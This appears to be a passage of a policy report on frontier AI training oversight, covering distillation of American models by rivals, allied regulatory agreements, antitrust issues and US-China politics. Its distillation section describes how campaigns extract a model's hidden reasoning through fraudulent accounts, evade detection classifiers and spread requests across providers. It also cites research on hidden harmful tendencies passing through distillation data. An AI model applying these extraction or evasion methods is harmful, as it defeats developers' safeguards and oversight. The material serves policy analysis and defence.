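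Pressure on host countries can work quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that Malaysia began requiring permits for chip exports after Washington threatened to restrict its supply, and that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. But Egan finds that even close allies have begun calling for AI compute from outside the United States. Using the same threat to impose rules on training could strengthen those calls, particularly if American developers were exempt.

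Egan prefers to give partners secure access to American compute while keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies. Her safeguards concern security and the balance of compute between countries, but an agreement could also include training oversight. The United Arab Emirates is a practical place to start. A 2025 deal would allow it to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and the November rule exempts some preapproved companies from its licence requirement for the country. Washington could make the example requirement a condition of preapproval for any company that trains frontier models there. The condition would also cover American developers that moved training there to avoid the requirement at home.

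## Limiting what rivals gain by distilling regulated models

Even with controls on chips and cloud access, a foreign developer can distill American models that are already on sale by training its own model on their answers. It can do this without paying for the oversight that the American developers paid for.

### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. A rival first writes prompts that exercise a skill it wants, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher and collects the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if it can get it. It then discards bad examples, such as code that fails its tests, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For each answer, training reduces this quantity:

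loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the ones before it. A token assigned a probability of 10 percent adds 2.3 to the sum, and one assigned 50 percent adds 0.7. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did.

Distillation saves a rival much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning (RL). American developers now spend more than half of their compute on RL and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model that solves a hard problem 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts to produce one success it can learn from. If the rival instead distills from a teacher model that solves the problem half the time, the teacher needs about two attempts, which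 run on the American company's chips. OpenAI also monitors all RL training of its most capable models, so a rival that replaces some of this training with distillation avoids some of the cost of oversight.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a rival can also use the teacher to write new training problems, remove errors from existing data and grade the student's attempts during RL.

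### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* made the first detailed accusation, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the developers had gained access through resellers. Anthropic identified the developers from network addresses, technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

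Anthropic made much larger claims in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic named seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
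| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Also named |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu AI | Not named | 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers then received Claude's answers while using a service sold as Kimi. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told those customers, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

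The totals depend partly on how Anthropic groups accounts into campaigns. In June it told senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. The number of exchanges in the September figure was five times larger but came from about 3,500 accounts.

Other American developers have described similar activity. CNAS reports that Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting a model's reasoning, though it did not name the company behind the campaign. OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods changed as OpenAI's defences improved.

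The White House endorsed the accusations in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, wrote that campaigns based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American capabilities, according to ASIS International. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of the developers' AI strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

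Outsiders cannot check who sent the requests without the American companies' logs, but some independent evidence suggests that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that both companies and researchers were training models on the outputs of American models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. These documents do not confirm the claims about fraudulent accounts.

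### Denials and the boundary of legitimate use

Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Alibaba did not answer the *Global Times*' request for comment. That newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named three months later.

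Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard practice when the US Commerce Department raised the matter in July. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Distillation is legal and common. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and academics use it in research. According to LawAI, Kratsios himself called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects to the term "distillation attack" because it could discredit these ordinary uses, but agrees that American companies should stop Chinese developers from bypassing their protections.

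American companies complain more narrowly that Chinese developers broke their terms of service by training competing models on the outputs. A law could more easily prohibit false identities and attempts to extract hidden reasoning than training on outputs, because a customer could request the same output for ordinary use. CNAS limits its definition of adversarial distillation to models built for foreign adversaries, so it excludes an American start-up that uses fake accounts, even though the developer whose model it distilled would lose just as much.

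### How the Institute for Progress reaches 6.5 months

IFP estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 months of a 13-month American lead. As ChinaTalk explains, IFP calculates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as leading Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad, and infers the 13-month lead from the past relationship between compute and capability. It bases the estimate of distillation's effect on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. The remaining 6.5 months matches the current gap given in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

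Under the formula used earlier, a compute ratio of 4 to 1 gives half the lead of a ratio of 16 to 1, so recovering half the lead at 16 to 1 is equivalent to quadrupling Chinese compute. This is a large effect for one technique, and it depends heavily on the starting ratio. The table subtracts the measured lead of 6.5 months from the lead that compute alone would predict. Distillation and every other method of catching up would together have to explain the difference.

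| American to Chinese compute | Months to explain if g = 13 | Months to explain if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1, IFP's ratio | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| 9 to 1, Parrack's national ratio | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 3.5 to 1, Parrack's ratio for one leading developer | −0.6 | 2.8 |

With thirteenfold growth and Parrack's ratio for individual developers, compute alone accounts for the measured lead, leaving no gain to attribute to distillation. IFP's ratio leaves a gain of 6.5 months, but some of that could come from other forms of drafting, such as buying cheaper training data. ChinaTalk thinks the gains from these other forms come on top of the 6.5 months, but if 6.5 months is the total, distillation must account for less than that.

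DeepSeek's experiments are also an imperfect guide to how much rivals gain from distillation. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. DeepSeek owned that best model and could see all its reasoning, whereas a company distilling Claude has to extract the reasoning and wants to improve a much stronger model than the one DeepSeek trained. To estimate how many months distillation saves, an analyst would also need to know how long the same improvement would have taken without it.

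The estimated amount of data is large overall but varies greatly between companies. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 6.4 billion in the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1. If the number of tokens per exchange was the same for each company, MiniMax would have collected 120 billion to 325 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion. DeepSeek's share is smaller than R1's fine-tuning dataset, so the campaign that Anthropic detected in February cannot explain much of DeepSeek's progress.

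A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It still considers the existing evidence strong enough to act on, partly because competitive companies would be unlikely to invest so much in a technique that did not work.

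Helen Toner, who leads CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, was more cautious in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She said distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. A distiller cannot copy a whole model, and Chinese companies also have talented researchers and other ways to obtain secrets. For example, a hacker stole information about OpenAI's methods in 2023, and a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips.

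In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert called the likely effect of the February campaigns "very mixed", partly because nobody knows how much other use went undetected. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, whose view is closer to IFP's, estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times.

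A legislator can treat the estimate that distillation is worth 6.5 months as plausible but should not rely on it. If it is right, defences that eliminated 43 percent of the gain would eventually add 2.8 months to the American lead, enough to offset the example requirement. If distillation is worth only three months, defences would have to eliminate 93 percent of the gain to offset it. Either way, the effect would take time, because Chinese developers keep what their models have already learned.

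### Whether safety carries over

Anthropic argues that models trained through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, but its February account includes no test of this claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that a rival may copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

Some safeguards cannot carry over to the student model because they are not part of the teacher's behaviour. The monitors and filters a developer runs around its model stay on the developer's servers. The results of the 60-day checks do not apply to the student either, since it is a different model with different faults.

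A rival that distils a regulated model can choose which behaviour its own model learns from the answers. A student model trained on many careful answers may learn to answer carefully, but the rival can remove the teacher's refusals from the data or replace them. Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects.

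Distillation can also pass on less visible tendencies, but mainly between closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A Chinese developer that pretrains its own base model is therefore unlikely to pick up an American model's hidden tendencies this way, whether good or bad.

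Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing safeguards. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from. R1 had weak safeguards, so a student of a safer teacher might do better. The researchers studied open distillation with full access to the teacher's outputs, and no published experiment shows how much safety remains after a covert campaign to distill a frontier model.

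The distilled models seem to gain dangerous skills. Anthropic said Zhipu had extracted cyber capabilities from American models to develop GLM-5.3, which US government testers judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The testers assessed the model's abilities, not its safeguards.

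The student therefore needs its own checks, and under the example requirement a regulator should not let a developer count oversight of the teacher towards the student's 10 percent.

### Hidden reasoning and detection

American developers protect their models' reasoning most carefully, because a student model trained on it can learn how to solve a problem as well as what to answer. Anthropic tells customers that, on several of its newest models, only the account that produced the reasoning or a linked account can reuse it. The company also prevents older models with weaker protection from reading it. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract the reasoning and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start.

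Anthropic said in October that these measures had cut the amount of reasoning data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent.

These are the companies' own figures. KultureGeek notes that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's, and that distillers may have moved to other providers. Extraction that Anthropic failed to detect would also look like a reduction.

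The difference between a 90 and a 99 percent reduction also matters. If the reduction applied to every token in the February campaigns, a 90 percent cut would leave 15 billion to 40 billion tokens, still several times the size of R1's fine-tuning dataset. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 billion to 4 billion, fewer than that dataset contains.

The reduction may also be temporary. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Hiding the reasoning gives less protection in coding, where a rival can test the code the teacher model writes. Some Chinese researchers with links to the military or the defence industry have published work on avoiding detection, according to Jamestown Foundation's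 *Chinese research details distillation for military use*.

Anthropic may give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue through these measures, according to Hindustan Times. At $50 billion in annual revenue, that would be $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, at least as much as the oversight compute for a $25 billion training run. The measures also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1 percent, which could still mean up to 100,000 wrongly blocked requests in every 100 million. Since September, it has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive.

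### Customer checks

Developers could ask heavy users to prove their identity. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 43,000 exchanges per account, so a check at 10,000 exchanges would have affected many of those accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so the same check would have missed most of the accounts involved. Developers therefore also need to look for groups of accounts that share payment details or send similar requests.

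Detecting distillation is difficult when customers can reach the same model through several companies. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with the models' developers. A distiller that spreads its requests across providers leaves each of them with only part of the evidence. Toner recommends that companies share information about distillation attempts and similar threats, which would also help them counter hacking and other misuse. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes a common defence framework led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

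Any such framework should cover older models. Anthropic said Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from its advanced Fable model, found the defences too strong and turned to Opus 4.6. If a law required protection only for new models, distillers would have the same reason to use the older ones.

### Sanctions and delayed release

The US government could also punish companies that distil American models without permission. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction such companies and add them to the Entity List, which would restrict their access to American goods and technology. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April would direct the government to identify and punish them.

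The Entity List alone may deter few of them. SenseTime has been on it since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025, both for reasons other than distillation, yet Anthropic accused both of distillation in September. The threat may work better against companies with large businesses abroad. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites one report that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House, and another that its founder thought ByteDance would never overtake Claude by copying it.

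If the founder is right, strong defences could eventually push Chinese developers towards more original research. This would probably slow them at first, because they would have to replace training data they now get cheaply.

A general ban on distillation would be very hard to enforce because, as War on the Rocks points out, any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A ban on gaining access by deception would be easier to apply, at least to resellers and cloud companies within the government's reach.

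Delayed release works even when detection fails, because outsiders cannot send prompts to a model that has not been released. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that the 60-day wait would postpone distillation of a new model by almost 60 days. But once one Chinese developer had distilled the new model and published its own weights, others could learn from those weights without using an American service.

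## Agreeing common requirements with allied countries

A government can act against a fraudulent account or an unlicensed data centre only within its jurisdiction. If its allies adopted the same oversight requirement, developers would have fewer places to train without oversight, and a developer that refused to comply would lose access to several markets.

### Which countries need to take part

An ally matters to the example requirement if it hosts frontier developers or large data centres, makes chips, or has a market that developers need.

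| What the country has | Where it is, outside China | How the country could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States | Supervise training directly |
| Large data centres | Mostly the United States, with smaller shares in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia | Refuse to host training without oversight |
| Chip production | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Refuse to supply countries without the requirement |
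| A large market | United States, European Union | Keep non-compliant models off the market |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which countries host a frontier developer. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train models below that threshold, so neither country qualifies.

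An effective group could therefore be small. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, most of its advanced chip production and two of its largest markets. Without the United States, the group would lose most of that compute, because all countries other than the United States and China together hold at most 18 percent of the world total.

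Allies without much compute can still combine their markets. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer complies only if leaving would cost it more than $5 billion in annual sales. A country that provides 5 percent of a developer's revenue reaches that level only if the developer earns $100 billion a year. Four such countries acting together reach it when the developer earns $25 billion a year, because the developer pays for oversight once and keeps all four markets.

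A group of five would leave its largest gap in the Gulf, where American developers already have commercial reasons to build, and another in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies rent American chips. The group could close both gaps by making chip supplies conditional on meeting the requirement, which is easier for these countries to accept if every supplier sets the same terms.

### What allied countries require now

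No ally has anything close to the example requirement. The table compares the main rules in late 2026.

| | Who is covered | Training methods | Reach abroad | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and risk reduction, no required method | Models on the Union market | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
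| United Kingdom | No law for frontier developers | Not regulated | None | None |
| South Korea | AI businesses, with safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | Risk management, no required method | Conduct that affects Korean users | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | AI developers, providers and business users | Voluntary guidelines | No explicit rule | None |
| United States, federal | Developers that volunteer models for review | Not regulated | None | None |
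| California and New York | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Published safety frameworks, no required method | Unstated in California, partial in New York | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

Schwab and colleagues looked at 20 jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. These jurisdictions agreed more on which subjects to cover than on which duties to impose. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

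Britain's position is the most surprising, given how much it has done to organise international work on AI safety. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain that the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate frontier development but had not done so a year later. They also point out that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's market power, so it has more to gain than either from a joint rule.

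A bill introduced in Washington in July 2026 would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. This power would be much stronger than any in the table, but the government could use it only in an emergency, while the example requirement applies to every large run.

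### Forms an agreement could take

Identical laws are the simplest kind of common requirement to understand but the hardest to negotiate, because allied parliaments would have to pass the same text and keep amending it together. New York did something similar when it amended its RAISE Act to match California's law, but the two states share a legal system and a federal government.

Shared technical standards require less of allied countries, because each country writes its own law and only the definitions and tests it refers to are shared. For the example requirement, a standard would have to specify which operations count as training, which count as oversight, and when the 60 days begin. Some of the groundwork exists. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a consortium at NIST, the US standards agency, that writes early drafts of testing standards for private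 standards bodies to develop.

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts checks that an ally has already carried out. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an article by the rector of the United Nations University, proposes that developers carry "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained and tested a model. Mutual recognition could save a lot of time. If five countries each imposed the 60-day wait and their regulators worked one after another, a release would take 300 days, compared with 60 if they accepted a single review. Developers might choose the most lenient auditor, however, so participating countries would need to recheck a sample of one another's work.

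*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions. A new International AI Organization would check whether a country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with companies, which lowers the risk that foreign inspectors learn a developer's secrets. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. The closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

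If the United Arab Emirates stayed outside such a scheme, a developer based there could lose its chip supply and its customers in member countries, so moving there to avoid oversight would make little sense.

Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring a country to write the trade limits into its own law before it can be certified. International agreements often fail because punishing a violator takes political effort and each member hopes another will make it. If the limits are already in law, punishment is automatic, and members have to make an effort to stop it. But if one very large market left, others might follow. Customs officers also cannot stop software the way they stop goods, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge.

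For the example requirement, it seems most practical to combine a shared standard for measuring compute, mutual recognition of the 60-day checks, and chip limits for countries that host large training runs without the standard or the checks. Certification of whole countries could come later, since it needs a new organisation.

### What the G7 and the testing network have produced

The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023. At the Evian summit in June 2026, G7 leaders placed no duty on developers. They promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

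Much of the discussion at Evian was about access to American AI. A US order issued days earlier had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use such models. An oversight agreement could reserve that access for countries that adopt the common requirement. But the threat of losing access encourages allies to find other suppliers. Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries build an alternative to the large AI companies. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI that Washington might shut off at any moment.

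The network of AI safety institutes has done more technical work. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* lists avoiding "a patchwork of global governance" among the American aims. The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reports that the exercise raised concerns about how much small differences in method could change the results. Mutual recognition depends on solving that problem, because two regulators who test the same model differently may disagree about whether it is safe to release.

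In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects a focus on the science of testing and that Britain is the network's coordinator. The network helps governments compare methods but cannot require a developer to submit a model.

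The most recent agreement is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out the main promises. Signatories will develop a common framework for evaluations, drawing on the network's work, and publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. The evaluations will cover loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons.

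A common framework of this kind could supply the tests for the 60-day wait, but the text sets no share of compute and no waiting period. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Bahrain is the only Gulf signatory, so the agreement does not cover the Emirates, where a developer would be more likely to train.

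### The global minimum tax as a precedent

Countries have already dealt with a similar problem in corporate tax. Companies moved profits to places with low rates, and each government feared that raising its own rate would drive away more. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, on a minimum rate of 15 percent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than that in some country, it owes:

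top-up tax = (15% − rate paid) × (profit there − allowance for local staff and physical assets)

Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country where it pays 5 percent, and the allowance is €20 million. The top-up is 10 percent of €80 million, or €8 million. The group now saves €2 million compared with being in a country that charges 15 percent. Without the top-up, it would save €10 million.

The order of collection gives low-tax countries a reason to cooperate. The country where the group earned the profit can collect the top-up tax first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. A low-tax country that refuses to take part therefore gives the revenue to other countries without keeping its tax advantage. Ireland, long known for its 12.5 percent corporate tax rate, introduced its own top-up tax in 2024.

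The United States helped negotiate the agreement but never adopted it. In 2025 the Trump administration rejected it, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the backup rules to American companies. The G7 agreed that June to exempt American groups from those rules, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. American groups must still pay any top-up tax that a host country collects on profits earned there.

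An AI version could use the same order. The country that hosts the training run would apply the requirement first, then the developer's home country, and finally the countries where it sells the model. If the host required only 2 percent of compute for oversight, the others would insist on the missing 8 percent, or 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a run of 10²⁶. It would need:

- a common way to count training compute and oversight;
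- a size threshold, so that the rule covers only the largest runs;
- reports from developers on where they train and what each host requires;
- no allowance for physical assets, because the data centre is where the unsupervised training would happen.

Oversight is harder to top up than tax because a government can collect missing tax years later, but nobody can add oversight to a finished training run. Charging the developer afterwards would recover the $2 billion it saved on a $25 billion run, but the model would still have been trained without oversight, and the developer would keep the 0.6 months it gained at g = 5. Developers would therefore have to register large runs before starting them. The waiting period is easier to top up, since a country that requires 60 days can add 40 to the host country's 20 before allowing sales.

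The American exemption from the minimum tax is the greater worry for an allied scheme. Only some of the companies the tax covers are American, but nearly all frontier developers outside China are. If Washington won the same exemption for them, allies could apply the requirement only to training in their own countries, where little of it takes place. Washington could also threaten to cut off access to the models, which would be a stronger threat than a retaliatory tax. An allied scheme therefore needs American participation from the start, or at least an American rule that the others can accept as equivalent.

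### Coordination among developers and antitrust law

Developers could also act before governments do. In the second step of Amodei's pacing plan, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing safety in September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* cites a report that they were working on an industry standards body.

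The legal difficulty comes from the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. The risk depends on what the companies agree:

| Agreement between developers | Antitrust risk |
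|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and weaknesses | Low, if they exchange no commercial plans |
| Use the same safety tests | Moderate, since the tests could keep rivals out |
| Delay releases or limit compute | High, because it directly limits competition |

Officials addressed the first kind in a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

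Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety. They probably can talk without one, but that does not make it lawful for them to agree on a delay.

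Smaller companies reasonably fear that the leading AI companies would write rules to suit themselves. Cohere's co-founder, Aidan Gomez, objected to rules written "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators Amodei favours have financial or personal ties to Anthropic, which is a good reason for a regulator to choose the auditors.

A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each developer would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with its rivals. It would also cover developers that refuse to cooperate. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. For the example requirement, private coordination is therefore most useful for developing tests and sharing results, while governments set the compute share and the wait.

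### Slow talks, weak standards and lost experiments

International negotiations may take too long for AI. Countries adopted a work plan for the minimum tax in May 2019 and first applied the tax in January 2024. If compute grew fivefold a year for that long, it would increase about 1,600-fold, and any threshold set at the start would be badly out of date. Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the structure of their organisation within six months of a summit and write the standards separately. Three years later the organisation does not exist. A country could avoid waiting by passing its own rule now, with a clause that recognises equivalent foreign rules as they appear. A technical committee could then update the thresholds without a new treaty.

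An agreement may also set a weak standard, because the most reluctant member has to accept it. The 15 percent tax rate is well below what most large economies charge. But even a low minimum reduces what a developer gains by moving. If allies agreed on 5 percent of compute and the United States kept 10, a developer that moved to an allied country would gain 0.4 months at g = 5 instead of 0.8. A weak agreement would be worse than none only if it stopped members from requiring more.

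A more serious objection is that common requirements would limit experimentation when nobody yet knows which oversight methods work on frontier models. If all the allies required the same method and it failed to detect deception, every regulated model would share the weakness. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Allies could agree on the share of compute and the evidence developers must provide, let each country approve different methods, and compare the results through the testing network. This would make equivalence harder to judge, but at this stage learning which methods work is probably worth more than uniformity.

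A group of democracies also leaves out many countries that would suffer from an accident or attack. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* therefore proposes a United Nations process and a certifying body with wider membership. This body would have more legitimacy, especially in countries that buy AI and have no say in how developers train it. But it would have to satisfy governments with very different interests, so it is better suited to extending an allied agreement than to negotiating the first one.

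## Anticipating how competition with China limits what governments will impose

An allied agreement needs American participation, and American politicians often cite China when they reject AI rules. This argument has worked best against proposals to slow or halt development, and less well against rules that cost companies less to follow. Domestic interests often explain the outcome at least as well as competition with China does.

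### The China argument in American decisions

Developers cited foreign competition when they opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI argued that only a federal framework would preserve the American advantage over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while xAI and eventually Anthropic supported it, as Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* recounts. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports another objection, that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them. The example requirement would face the same objection.

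Governor Newsom did not mention China in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He objected that a threshold based on size would miss small but dangerous models and ignore how people use large ones. He also rejected the view that California had no role in national security risks. Local competitiveness may still have influenced him, since he began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. The industry had also lobbied hard against the bill.

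In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Abiri reports that its supporters warned of losing an arms race with China. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies also had a reason separate from China to want the moratorium, because they would prefer a single national standard. Their trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted that year.

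President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order cited a race with adversaries and the burden of complying with 50 sets of rules. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president cannot override state law. Even so, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before a court ruled. EPIC says the new law, which relies on notices, drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

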